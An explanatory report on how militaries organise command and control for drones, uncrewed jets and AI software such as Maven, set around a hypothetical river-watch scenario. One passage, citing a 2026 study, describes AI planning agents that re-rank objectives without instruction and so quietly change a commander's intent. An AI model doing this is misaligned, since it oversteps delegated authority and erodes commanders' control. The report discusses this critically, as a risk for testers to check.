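# How militaries organise command and control for AI-enabled and autonomous systems

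## What command and control means when machines act

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and equipment through which a military commander directs forces. For most of history those forces were people, who could read an order, ask what it meant and work out what to do when it no longer fitted the situation. Armed forces now also direct drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats, and software does a growing share of the directing. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Most of these machines still need several people to operate them. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a single small attack drone, typically a pilot, someone watching the sensor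 feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who approves the strike.

Headquarters are also starting to use AI software. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched "Agent Network", in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*).

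Armed forces have not agreed on how to organise command and control for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Some use a platform-based model, building autonomy into each vehicle and buying, testing and commanding the two together. Others use an enterprise model, supplying data, AI and tasking tools to the whole force as one shared layer. In Ukraine, much of the software grew out of requests from front-line units. In April 2026, the US defence secretary told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a separate command for autonomous warfare.

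### A river to watch overnight

A brigade commander, in charge of a few thousand soldiers, might want twelve drones of three different makes to watch 20 km of river in the brigade's sector overnight. If a vehicle crosses, headquarters must receive a report within five minutes. No drone may fly over a hospital near the bank.

The order leaves a lot open. Twelve drones along 20 km have about 1.7 km each, but only while all twelve are in the air. Whenever one lands for a fresh battery, the stretch another drone has to cover gets longer. It is also unclear whether the five minutes start when a vehicle enters the water or when a camera detects it, and whether a farmer's tractor counts. Three makes of drone also tend to require three control programs because, as Bondar and Mande point out, each manufacturer's software solves the control problem only for its own drones.

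Suppose a truck crosses and drives behind the hospital. Following the truck would break one instruction, and losing it would defeat the purpose of another. A lieutenant would radio for guidance, or make a judgement and defend it in the morning. A drone's response depends on choices that people made earlier, perhaps without this case in mind.

### Command, control and a thermostat

Command is the authority to set objectives, accept risk and answer for the result. Control is directing and adjusting forces while they carry out an order. For example, deciding that a set of river crossings warrants twelve drones for a night is command, while moving one of those drones from a quiet stretch of the river to a busy one is control.

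The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as lawful authority held by one person, never a headquarters, and control as the regulation of forces in line with that person's intent. British usage puts more weight on equipment. *Command and Control in the Future* (Lucas, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the UK Ministry of Defence, uses a definition of command and control (C2) as a "socio-technical system", meaning people and equipment together. Even NATO's own centre for the subject, the C2COE, writes in its *Conceptual Framework* (2020) that the concept behind the term "remains somehow confusing and vague".

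Some of the confusion comes from treating command and control as a single idea. Alberts and Hayes (2006) use a household thermostat to distinguish them in *Understanding Command and Control*. Choosing the room's temperature is command. Control turns that choice into rules for the readings at which the heater and air conditioner switch on and off. Engineers can easily automate such rules without anyone thinking that the thermostat is in command.

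Alberts and Hayes then suppose that the person wants the room to be comfortable and does not care about the temperature as such. No instrument measures comfort, so the designer has to measure related things such as humidity and air movement, watch the occupants for sweat and chattering teeth, or ask them. In each case somebody has to translate comfort into readings, and the readings can be fine while the occupants are uncomfortable. In the final version of the example, the occupants work the heaters, fans and windows themselves. Control is now decentralised, and one person may open a window while another turns up the heat. A commander with twelve drones has both problems, because no sensor directly measures whether the commander's purpose is being met, and the drones' adjustments can interfere with each other.

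The two derive a working rule from this. Once an operation has begun, control can change roles and resources within the limits set by command, but only command can change the intent. In the river example, re-routing a drone around the hospital is control, while deciding that the truck matters more than the hospital is command because it changes the commander's intent.

Separating command from control matters because a machine can take over much of the adjusting without gaining any authority over the objective. A force can then ask whether each task belongs to command or to control, rather than treating every task given to software as a loss of command. Richard and colleagues use the distinction as a boundary that testers can look for in a system to which people have delegated authority. They also give a reason to doubt that the boundary will hold without safeguards, listing among the properties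 of AI agents a tendency to adjust priorities as circumstances change, without explicit instruction. A planning agent that re-ranks its objectives has altered intent, even if its manual labels the function as control. How often that would happen in a headquarters is unknown, because their study reviewed published testing practice and did not put any agents through trials.

Under the U.S. Army's rules, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and this does not change when machines act. A human subordinate who misuses delegated authority must answer to the commander for it, and the commander in turn answers for the subordinate. A drone cannot be held accountable, so all the responsibility falls on the people who set its task and sent it out.

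### Stating the purpose and leaving the method open

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, the result wanted and the limits. It leaves the method to subordinates. The Army wants it brief enough for soldiers two levels down to remember, and clear enough to act on when the plan no longer works. Its manual reprints a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman replied within days with his own plan, which showed Grant that he had understood.

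Mission command is the practice of giving subordinates intent of this kind and letting them choose how to achieve it. It goes back to Prussian reforms after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena, and the German army adopted it in its regulations in 1888. It is useful because no single person knows enough, or could work fast enough, to make every important decision in a battle, and the officer on the spot often sees more than the staff in the rear. Subordinates who know the purpose of their orders can also carry on when communications fail. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, argues that America's adversaries now organise themselves to disrupt the communications and decision-making on which US forces depend.

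How tightly commanders should control their units depends on the situation. The U.S. Army recommends tight control where many units must act in close sequence, as in a helicopter assault or an opposed river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. Legal ambiguity, poor training and low trust are also reasons for tighter control.

Risk is the first obstacle to applying this to machines. The US definition of intent makes a statement of acceptable risk optional, and Alberts and Hayes object that intent without a position on risk means little. They allow the risk to go unstated only if the situation is normal and education, training and doctrine have already taught everyone what is acceptable. Officers spend years acquiring that background, while a drone has only what its designers and operators gave it. On the river, a company commander would have some idea of how many drones are worth losing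 for a confirmed sighting, but somebody must specify that number for the software.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, are more optimistic. The international debate on autonomous weapons has long centred on "meaningful human control", which they define as a relationship in which a person supervises a system's actions and can intervene. They object that this needs a steady communications link, which an enemy will try to cut, and that it sacrifices the speed for which armies want autonomy. They argue that as machines grow more capable, the human role should move from control to command, where the person states the intent and the machine acts within it as a subordinate would.

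The evidence Hepworth and colleagues present falls short of establishing their proposal. They list the principles of mission command with ratings, taken from earlier work, of whether each can apply to a machine. Competence and risk acceptance get a yes, and mutual trust gets a no. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative all get "Yes and No", depending on context, and delegation depends on those four. The yes for risk acceptance is generous. A machine can calculate the chance of losing a drone, but accepting a risk means answering for it afterwards, and the Army's rule leaves that responsibility with the commander. Hepworth and colleagues offer an illustrative scenario but no field trial, so their work is best read as a proposal about where the human role ought to go.

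### Decision rights, interactions and information

Two headquarters can issue the same order but operate in quite different ways. Alberts and Hayes describe such differences along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights (who may decide what, and whose approval they need), the pattern of interaction (who deals with whom), and the distribution of information (who knows what). They draw these as the axes of a cube but concede that the axes are not really independent. Decision rights come first because they shape who deals with whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. An organisation's place in the cube depends on how it actually behaves, which may differ a good deal from its official chart.

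A rigid headquarters and a delegated one sit near opposite corners of the cube. Given the river to watch, they might look like this:

| Dimension | Rigid headquarters | Delegated headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Brigade staff approve every change to a drone's route | Each drone team moves its own drones within the commander's limits |
| Interaction | Teams report upward and wait for orders through fixed channels | Neighbouring teams arrange to cover each other's gaps |
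| Information | The brigade sees every feed, each team only its own | Every team sees all sightings and all drone positions |

Large forces operate somewhere between the corners, and neither corner is better in itself. Alberts and Hayes think central direction works well when the situation changes slowly and everyone understands it, but hinders a force when the situation changes fast. *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015), a briefing for a Pentagon study of autonomy, concludes from research since Alberts and Hayes that no single approach suits every mission. A force needs several approaches and the ability to notice when it should switch between them.

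Their briefing includes a simulation of how staffs prepare targets. In the existing process, staff e-mailed target folders to fixed recipients, and review boards met on a timetable. In the redesigned process, staff kept the folders in a shared space, work went to whoever had capacity, and priority targets went to review as soon as they were ready. Preparation times fell and the workload evened out. Because the redesign changed all three dimensions at once, the result doesn't show which change produced the improvement, and a simulation can't establish how much a real staff would gain.

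Equipment limits how far commanders can delegate authority. *Transforming DOD for Agile Multidomain Command and Control* (Creviston, 2020) gives an example from air defence. A joint commander may want to delegate the defence of one sector to a field commander, but find that the networks cannot deliver the necessary data that far forward, which would leave the field commander with the authority to make decisions but without the data needed to make them.

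Software can also have the opposite effect and redistribute authority that nobody meant to give up. An AI agent that picks which sources to query shapes what the commander gets to consider, which Richard and colleagues count as a transfer of decision rights. A program that coordinates other programs takes over exchanges that staff officers used to handle. An agent whose memory lasts from one shift to the next gives the incoming watch context it never had before. All three dimensions change, often without anyone explicitly deciding to change them. Richard and colleagues reason from the properties of such systems and have no measurements from working headquarters, but the mechanism is plausible enough that a force buying this software should expect to redraw its lines of authority.

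### Autonomy in the vehicle and autonomy in the software

Alberts and Conley use the same vocabulary to distinguish autonomy from automation. Automation, as with the thermostat, gives an agent selected decision rights to use within specified rules. Autonomy, as with Sherman, gives an agent decision rights within the bounds of intent, and that agent may be a person, a robot or a piece of software.

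Bondar and Mande distinguish two levels at which machines can hold such rights. The first is the vehicle itself. A drone with enough autonomy on board plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals and recognises what it is looking for, so it stays useful when jamming or terrain cuts the link to its pilot. The second is the orchestration layer, software that assigns tasks to many vehicles at once and keeps them from interfering with one another. It also combines their reports into a common operational picture, a shared, current display of friendly forces, enemy forces and tasks. Much of its appeal is that it could raise fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct without losing performance. Fan-out is well below one when each attack drone needs three to six people.

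Either level can exist without the other. Twelve capable drones with no orchestration layer might navigate perfectly but all follow the same truck, leaving 18 km of river unwatched. Under good orchestration, twelve simple drones would divide the river sensibly until the enemy jammed the link, and then drift off course or come down. The levels also fail differently, since a fault in one vehicle means losing that vehicle, while a fault in the shared software can misdirect every vehicle.

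Progress towards autonomy is harder to establish than the marketing suggests. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded complete autonomy inside a vehicle and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, yet later in the same paper they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Narrower functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, are routine in Ukraine. The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Bondar and Mande want regulators to apply this definition to the orchestration software as well as to the drone.

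From here on, "platform" means only a vehicle or weapon, such as a drone, ship or robot, which is how most military writers use it. Software companies use the word for their products. An officer would therefore take a "platform-based" approach to mean autonomy vehicle by vehicle, while a software salesman would take it to mean nearly the opposite, one software product for everybody. Writers on the subject switch between the two meanings. Richard and colleagues, for example, use the word for ships and aircraft that carry sensors and also, in a list with databases and tools, for systems that an agent can connect to.

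### Three questions that run together

The debate over how to organise these forces mixes three questions. Should the autonomy be in the vehicles or in the software that directs them? Should the design start from a headquarters' view of the whole force or from what front-line units need? Should the forces belong to the existing services and units or to a new command?

Bondar and Mande answer all three in a single argument. They want autonomy in the orchestration layer. They think Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, succeeded because it grew from below. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. They contrast it with CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and forces across services and allies, which they fault for starting at the top. They also want a new cross-service Pentagon body to deliver an American equivalent of Delta. Each answer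 may be right, but none follows from the others. The second and third are in tension, since a central body with a mandate over every service is an odd way to grow software from the front line up. Bondar and Mande try to resolve this by having the military state the problem, leave the solution to industry and use the software in training from the first day.

It is possible to accept one of these answers and reject another, as Creviston does. Creviston also wants the US military to integrate its data and networks across the services, which is most of what an orchestration layer needs. But Creviston gives the opposite answer to the third question, arguing that AI and autonomy will do the most good spread through the existing forces and should not be put in a dedicated service.

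The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" are also confusing because they can describe either how people design software or how they make decisions in battle. Lucas and colleagues use them in the second sense, to describe a recurring dilemma between giving individuals autonomy and keeping everyone to one purpose. Software developed to meet the needs of soldiers in the trenches can still let a general watch every drone on the front and overrule its pilot, and a program that a ministry designed can let sergeants make decisions.

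A force can therefore combine the four arrangements, since they do not all address the same problem. The platform-based and enterprise models differ in where they place autonomy and its tools, while front-line software concerns design and a separate command concerns organisation. The brigade commander's twelve drones might navigate by themselves, take their tasks from a program that began as a corporal's map, and belong to an autonomous-systems command that has lent them out until dawn.

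## Autonomy as part of each vehicle

In the platform-based model, a service buys a drone, ship or robot together with the control station, on-board software and crew training needed to run it. The vehicle then joins an existing unit and comes under that unit's commander. Armed forces have bought aircraft and artillery this way for generations. The first crew can start work without a new headquarters or an agreement on how the whole force will share data.

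### From the commander to the machine

The commander tells the drone unit what to achieve and what to avoid. The unit's leader divides the work and gives each crew a task. The crew enters its task into the control station, typically as a route or search area, a height and some boundaries, and the on-board software flies the drone according to those settings. The drone receives only the settings, but the crew also knows the commander's reasons for the task. A crew member watches the drone's camera feed and can change the settings when they no longer suit the commander's purpose.

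Suppose the brigade on the river has four drones of each make and one crew per make. Each of the three crews covers about 6.7 km of the bank. If one drone in four is always on the ground for a battery change, the other three watch about 2.2 km each. Each crew also marks the hospital on its own map, so the ban on flying over it depends on three people drawing the same boundary in three different programs.

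This works well when the truck crosses in the middle of a crew's stretch. A crew member sees it, rules out the farmer's tractor and radios brigade headquarters with minutes to spare. If the truck drives behind the hospital, the crew can send a drone round to look from the other side, or ask the brigade which instruction matters more.

Crews have trouble handing over targets and sharing drones. If the truck drives into the next stretch, the first crew cannot transfer its track to the neighbouring crew. Somebody reads out a position over the radio, and the neighbours search for a truck that matches. A crew that loses two drones cannot borrow replacements, because its control station cannot fly other makes. The neighbours have to cover the gap by thinning out coverage of their own stretches.

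### The case for one crew and its machine

Responsibility is easy to trace under this arrangement. If a drone strays over the hospital, the brigade commander knows which crew was flying it, and the crew can check its own inputs. If software directed all twelve drones, the commander would also have to question its supplier and whoever set its priorities.

Testers can also test the vehicle, software, weapon and operator together before combat. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes these tests for Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet. The Air Force first flew the jet with inert weapons to check its handling. It then checked in simulation that the aircraft passed an operator's commands to the weapon exactly. In July 2026 it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Engineers who find a fault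 in tests like these have one aircraft and its operator to examine, which is a far smaller job than finding a fault in software that directs a whole force.

Crews who stay with one type of vehicle also come to know it well. In April 2026, airmen from the new Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Unit members, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled every sortie, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Air Data News' *US Air Force lets operational crews fly CCA drones* reports that they also maintained the jet, handled its weapons and turned it round between flights, to test how a small team could keep it flying. They worked alongside a test wing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.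 The Air Force wanted a first set of tactics and procedures from people who would have to use them. Some of what the airmen learned about the YFQ-44A, though, will be of little use to a crew that operates another aircraft.

The last argument is that a crew can continue a mission without a wide network. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines two F-35A pilots flying to strike a hardened facility when their communications degrade badly. The pilots use the information available in the cockpit to weigh fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders. They change their approach, release cruise missiles from a distance and withdraw without further contact with headquarters. The missiles refine their own course and aim point in flight. Visser, who writes from within the Australian Defence Force, concludes that machines should handle adaptation while people continue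 to judge risk and decide whether to proceed.

Visser built this hypothetical scenario from doctrine and published descriptions of the equipment. It favours the argument because a hardened building doesn't move, so a plan made before the flight is still good after the radios fail. The truck on the river would be a harder test because it could move.

### When the radio link fails

The crew still needs a link to its own vehicle. Bondar and Mande call this link the tether and regard it as the critical weakness that uncrewed vehicles share. Distance, the curve of the Earth and jamming can all break it.

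Navigation aids and target recognition are already routine on drones in Ukraine, and a drone with both can finish an attack on a target that its pilot chose before the link dropped. No military has fielded a system that carries out the complete sequence, from receiving a goal to choosing how to strike. Some steps in that sequence are more mature than others, so "autonomous" in a sales brochure may refer to any one of them.

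How much on-board autonomy helps a drone that loses its link depends on the mission. An attack drone near its target can still do what the crew sent it to do. In reconnaissance, autonomy is more likely to save the drone than the mission, because the drone's job is to report what it sees. A drone watching the river might fly its pattern and recognise the truck but have no way to notify headquarters within five minutes. Its designers could program it to fly back into radio range whenever it sees something, but then it would leave its stretch unwatched while a vehicle was crossing.

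### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The U.S. Air Force is taking the model much further with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. One motive for using uncrewed aircraft is to avoid large operations to rescue downed crews. The United States lost an F-15E over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, and Bondar and Mande report that rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

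In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. By September the service was planning for at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The contracts cover the first three production lots. The Air Force has not said how it will divide them, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that each company's share will depend partly on how quickly it delivers.

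As of December 2026 no CCA is in operational service, but testing has moved quickly. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) described the first flight of several CCA together, in which Shield AI's Hivemind software flew tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. On 2 December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported the General Atomics jet's missile launch. Large exercises with crewed aircraft are only beginning, and the first was to be Emerald Flag, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026).

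### Who commands the uncrewed jet

In the summer of 2026, CCA prototypes flew next to crewed fighters whose pilots had no control over them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a flight in early October in which an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The jet's software then flew the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The pilot acted much like a flight leader with a human wingman, assigning tasks and leaving the flying to the other aircraft.

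F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCA from the air. TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First Fighters To Control Fighter Drone* quotes a budget request for their kits, which include tablets and cables. Some tests have put the operator on the ground. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a project website, lists a flight in which a ground operator commanded a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. In another test, an F-35 pilot in a jet on the ground tasked an airborne MQ-20, an older drone standing in for a CCA, over a low-orbit satellite link, according to European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026). The satellite link lets the pilot control drones from farther away, but it depends on the kind of wide network that the platform-based model was meant to avoid.

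The U.S. Air Force states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon and that this operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. Once the operator has decided, the aircraft can run the firing sequence itself within limits set by the pilot. Taken literally, the rule forbids a CCA to fire when it has no link to its operator, so an enemy who could not shoot the aircraft down might jam the link to stop it from firing.

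CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from about 2024, compares control of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) by the pilot in the nearest fighter with control by an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs a whole air campaign. In one scenario, F-35s and CCA are hunting enemy fighters together when headquarters learns that more enemy fighters are heading for a valuable friendly aircraft hundreds of miles away. If the centre can direct the CCA separately from the flight leader, it can send them to defend that aircraft while the F-35s continue their hunt at greater risk.

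For the pilot, the same order takes away half the formation in the middle of a fight. *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends that the pilot direct the CCA in missions where the situation changes by the second, and that the centre direct them in missions where the force must concentrate on one objective. The reasoning is sensible, but it rests on fictional campaigns, and CSIS calls for war games and experiments to test it. The paper also doesn't say what should happen when one type of mission turns into the other, as it does in the example. The commander who lends CCA to a fighter squadron needs to say beforehand who can take them back and how the pilot will find out.

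### Mission software from another supplier

The CCA programme departs from the traditional model because the Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that carries out the mission under separate contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately".

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) carries two kinds of software. Safety-critical flight software keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy software takes a task, such as patrolling an area or engaging a target, and works out what the aircraft should do next. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns, sets standard interfaces between the two. A supplier that follows the standard can write mission software for an aircraft it did not build, and can update it without changing the flight software.

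The Air Force has good evidence that the A-GRA interface works. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reported in February 2026 that A-GRA was being installed in aircraft from more than one manufacturer, with mission software from RTX Collins and Shield AI. Open Arsenal lists flights in which both companies' software flew both prototypes. On one flight, a YFQ-44A began under Shield AI's software and switched in mid-air to Anduril's. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft made a similar switch, flying a patrol and engaging a target under Shield AI's Hivemind before returning to Northrop's own software.

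The U.S. Air Force chose six suppliers of mission software and funded three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month contests. It plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can license software from any of the six for six years, which keeps the competition going. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs in combat, judged partly on their feedback.

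This weakens one of the arguments for the platform-based model. Two aircraft and six suppliers make twelve combinations, and testing one gives only limited evidence about the other eleven. A single main supplier would usually reduce the number to two. Open Arsenal, which promotes the standard, says software can be moved between aircraft in hours instead of months. Because the flight software is separate, testers need not prove again that the jet can fly. They still need to find out whether the new software chases a decoy and how it behaves when the pilot's directive is ambiguous, and a successful switch in mid-air does not show either.

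In other respects CCA remain close to the model. The mission software runs on board, and in the October test one pilot gave it directives. A-GRA lets the Air Force change the mission software in each aircraft without adding a layer that directs all of them.

### Crews, control stations and other services' drones

The model's main drawback is the number of people it needs. Bondar and Mande put this at three to six for one first-person-view drone, an attack drone that its pilot steers through an on-board camera. That matters a great deal in a war where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strikes on both sides. Every drone in a typical strike needs its own pilot, while one engineer might prepare several payloads and one commander might approve several strikes. On the river, the brigade would need nine pilots at any moment to keep nine drones in the air, plus people to watch the feeds, change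 batteries and take the next shift.

Supporters can reply that this is a problem of immature autonomy, and that better on-board software will cut the number of pilots. The October flight supports this, since the F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed jet while flying his or her own aircraft, but it involved only one uncrewed jet and the combat was simulated. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected, as Trevithick reported in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026). Past proposals range from three to eight CCA for each crewed fighter, and it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. Experiments with operators will have to establish how far fan-out can rise. Even with better software, an engineer will still have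 to arm the drone.

Another drawback is that different makers' control stations are often incompatible. Bondar and Mande give AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND and Anduril's Lattice as examples. A force that buys several makes pays for several training courses and may come to depend on each maker for changes. A-GRA is the best available solution, because it shows that a buyer with enough money and patience can impose a common interface without building one system for everybody. The Air Force has so far demonstrated this on a few types of combat jet. A brigade with three makes of small drone has much less leverage over its suppliers, and a standard connection between software and airframe would not by itself let one crew fly another crew's drones.

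The last problem arises when the nearest weapon belongs to another service. In Bondar and Mande's example, an Army reconnaissance drone finds a target, but the closest weapon is a Navy loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has something to attack. They want software that would let the Army drone cue the Navy weapon directly. Without it, the Army crew has to report the target up the chain of command, and someone there has to reach the right Navy crew before the target moves.

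The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps are coordinating on common control architectures for their CCA. Trevithick describes the goal as letting operators in all three services exchange control of drones during a mission. A Navy pilot could then take over an Air Force jet that was already in the right place. Exchanging control would help less with the Army's target, because someone first has to know that the Navy munition is there, and neither crew's control station shows both the target and the munition.

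## One shared software layer for the force

The enterprise model is meant to show the Army's targets and the Navy's munitions on one screen. Units connect their sensors and vehicles, from any manufacturer, to shared tools that a central office provides. A commander can then search the whole force for whatever suits a task, instead of choosing from the few machines their own unit owns.

The largest working example is the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that US forces use to combine intelligence, find targets and plan strikes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command (a joint headquarters that directs forces from several services) was already using it in March 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000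 users in January to more than 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran.

### The case for sharing

Supporters of a shared software layer point to how headquarters work without one. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes analysts in large operations centres who read from several displays and type what they find into yet another system. Officials call this "swivel chair" analysis. It is slow, and AI tools can't search the data because it is held in separate systems with different formats and security classifications.

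Connecting two systems can remove a round of this work. Planners at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used to get a plan from one group and information about supplies from another, then combine them in documents and slides to see whether the plan was feasible. The Pentagon's AI office connected the two data systems, so a planner can now see a supply problem on screen and change the plan at once.

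Sharing software also lets an officer who learns Maven in one headquarters use it in the next. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the U.S. Army is preparing an eight-hour course for Maven operators and adding the software to its staff college curriculum. The head of the Pentagon's AI office said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

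A shared software layer does not by itself let any commander use any suitable drone, because seeing a drone on a map does not confer the right to move it. If a brigade and the division above it both want the same four drones at midnight, the software can display both requests, but somebody must have decided beforehand which takes priority. If a force installs the shared layer without changing the rules on who can assign drones, commanders will see the drones on the map but still have to request them by telephone.

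### How Maven turns data into an order

Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, publicly demonstrated Maven in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes the demonstration from the first image to the strike.

Maven puts many feeds on one map, including drone video, satellite images, the locations of friendly troops and the state of their supplies. Users can switch each kind of data on and off. Algorithms search the images for objects such as vehicles. When a user selects an object with a few clicks, Maven records it as a "detection" and adds it to a queue, where staff add information and decide what to do about it.

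The software then proposes courses of action and helps staff identify the best aircraft, gun or other asset for the job. A person selects a proposal, and staff send the order from the same system. Before Maven, according to Stanley, decision-makers looked at eight or nine systems every day.

The demonstration ended with the order, but a headquarters also has to find out whether the order worked. In October 2024 the Pentagon team for joint command and control listed twelve functions its systems should perform, including monitoring whether operations have met their objectives. After a strike, the headquarters needs new images of the target to decide whether to attack again. In the river example, it has to check that the drone has found the truck and that the drone's own stretch of river still has cover.

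A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the demonstration would give viewers the false impression that AI was running the war. In the process Stanley showed, people chose the target and the response. The demonstration did not show how carefully officers review proposals when they are tired and have already seen many that night.

### The river on a shared map

Suppose the brigade has Maven, and all three makes of drone send Maven their positions and video. The staff mark the hospital once, on a shared map. They can see nine drones in the air and three on the ground, along with any gap in coverage that opens when a battery runs low. They may also find help from outside the brigade, such as a radar that belongs to the division.

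At ten past two a truck crosses. Image-recognition software or a soldier watching the video marks it, and the detection appears on the map with a time and position. An officer checks it against other feeds and rules out the tractor. Headquarters can now easily meet the five-minute limit because it gets the sighting directly instead of waiting for a crew to describe it over the radio.

The truck turns along the bank and disappears behind the hospital. At 40 km/h it will travel more than 3 km in five minutes. Each drone covers only about 2.2 km, so the truck could soon be in another crew's stretch. The software might propose moving the neighbouring drone to the far side of the hospital, asking the division for its radar, or waiting at the point where the road emerges. The officer on watch chooses the neighbouring drone. The truck's last known track stays on the map, so the second crew knows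 where to look.

What happens next depends on whether the drone's control station accepts tasks from Maven, which Stanley did not explain in the demonstration. If it does, the order can arrive as a route with the hospital boundary attached. If it doesn't, the officer sends a message, and the crew type the route into their own program and rely on their own copy of the boundary. A supplier can truthfully call either arrangement "integrated". Both give the brigade a shared picture, but only the first gives it shared tasking.

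### From Future Combat Systems to CJADC2

In the early 2000s, the U.S. Army tried to replace much of its heavy equipment with new crewed vehicles, robots, drones and sensors on one network. It developed the vehicles and the network together under its Future Combat Systems programme, so problems with either could delay both. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009.

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) went to the opposite extreme, as a concept rather than a programme. It is supposed to guide the services and commands as each buys its own equipment. Pentagon leaders set out its goals in 2019 and added data sharing with allies in 2023, which is why the name includes "Combined". The early slogan was "every sensor to every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now consider that aim unrealistic and unhelpful.

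Each service responded with its own effort. The Navy's Project Overmatch is developing a network for ships that operate far apart. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which connects its programmes with those of the Space Force, progressed slowly at first. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) credits the Air Force with better planning documents, but Defense One (2023) quotes the auditors' finding that it "has not delivered any capabilities to date".

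Bondar and Mande regard these efforts as the fragmentation that CJADC2 was supposed to end, and they count the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis among them. Overmatch and the Air Force system support their point, but Dynamis is a poor example because the Marine Corps uses it to spread Maven. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that, since 1 October 2026, authorised Marines at every level of the commands covered by the licence have been able to get a Maven account. That is close to what supporters of the enterprise model want every service to do.

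### What the auditors found

GAO's 2025 audit found that the Pentagon had no framework for deciding which CJADC2 projects to fund or for measuring their progress. The audit took more than two years and included interviews with officials from the services and all eleven combatant commands. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The team in charge had produced strategies, design guides and campaign plans since 2020, but Air Force officials and some of the commands said these documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

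The twelve functions were an improvement, and officials in the services welcomed them, but the list did not show which function a headquarters should fund first. Indo-Pacific Command asked for guidance on priorities because so many groups were working on the same problems in different ways. Individual commands had separate systems that met their own needs. Indo-Pacific Command had a network for coordinating strikes across the services, Central Command had a system for sharing information with allies, and Space Command had one for combining data from space systems. GAO expected the Pentagon to reach its joint goal slowly and inefficiently on this path, "if at all".

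Some obstacles have little to do with software. If an analyst gives a report too high a classification, an ally who needs it cannot read it. Officials told GAO they knew of no organisation working on this problem, and CJADC2's leaders said that solving such problems was beyond their remit. Suppliers' proprietary interfaces also made it harder to connect and update programs, and some officials worried about becoming dependent on a single company.

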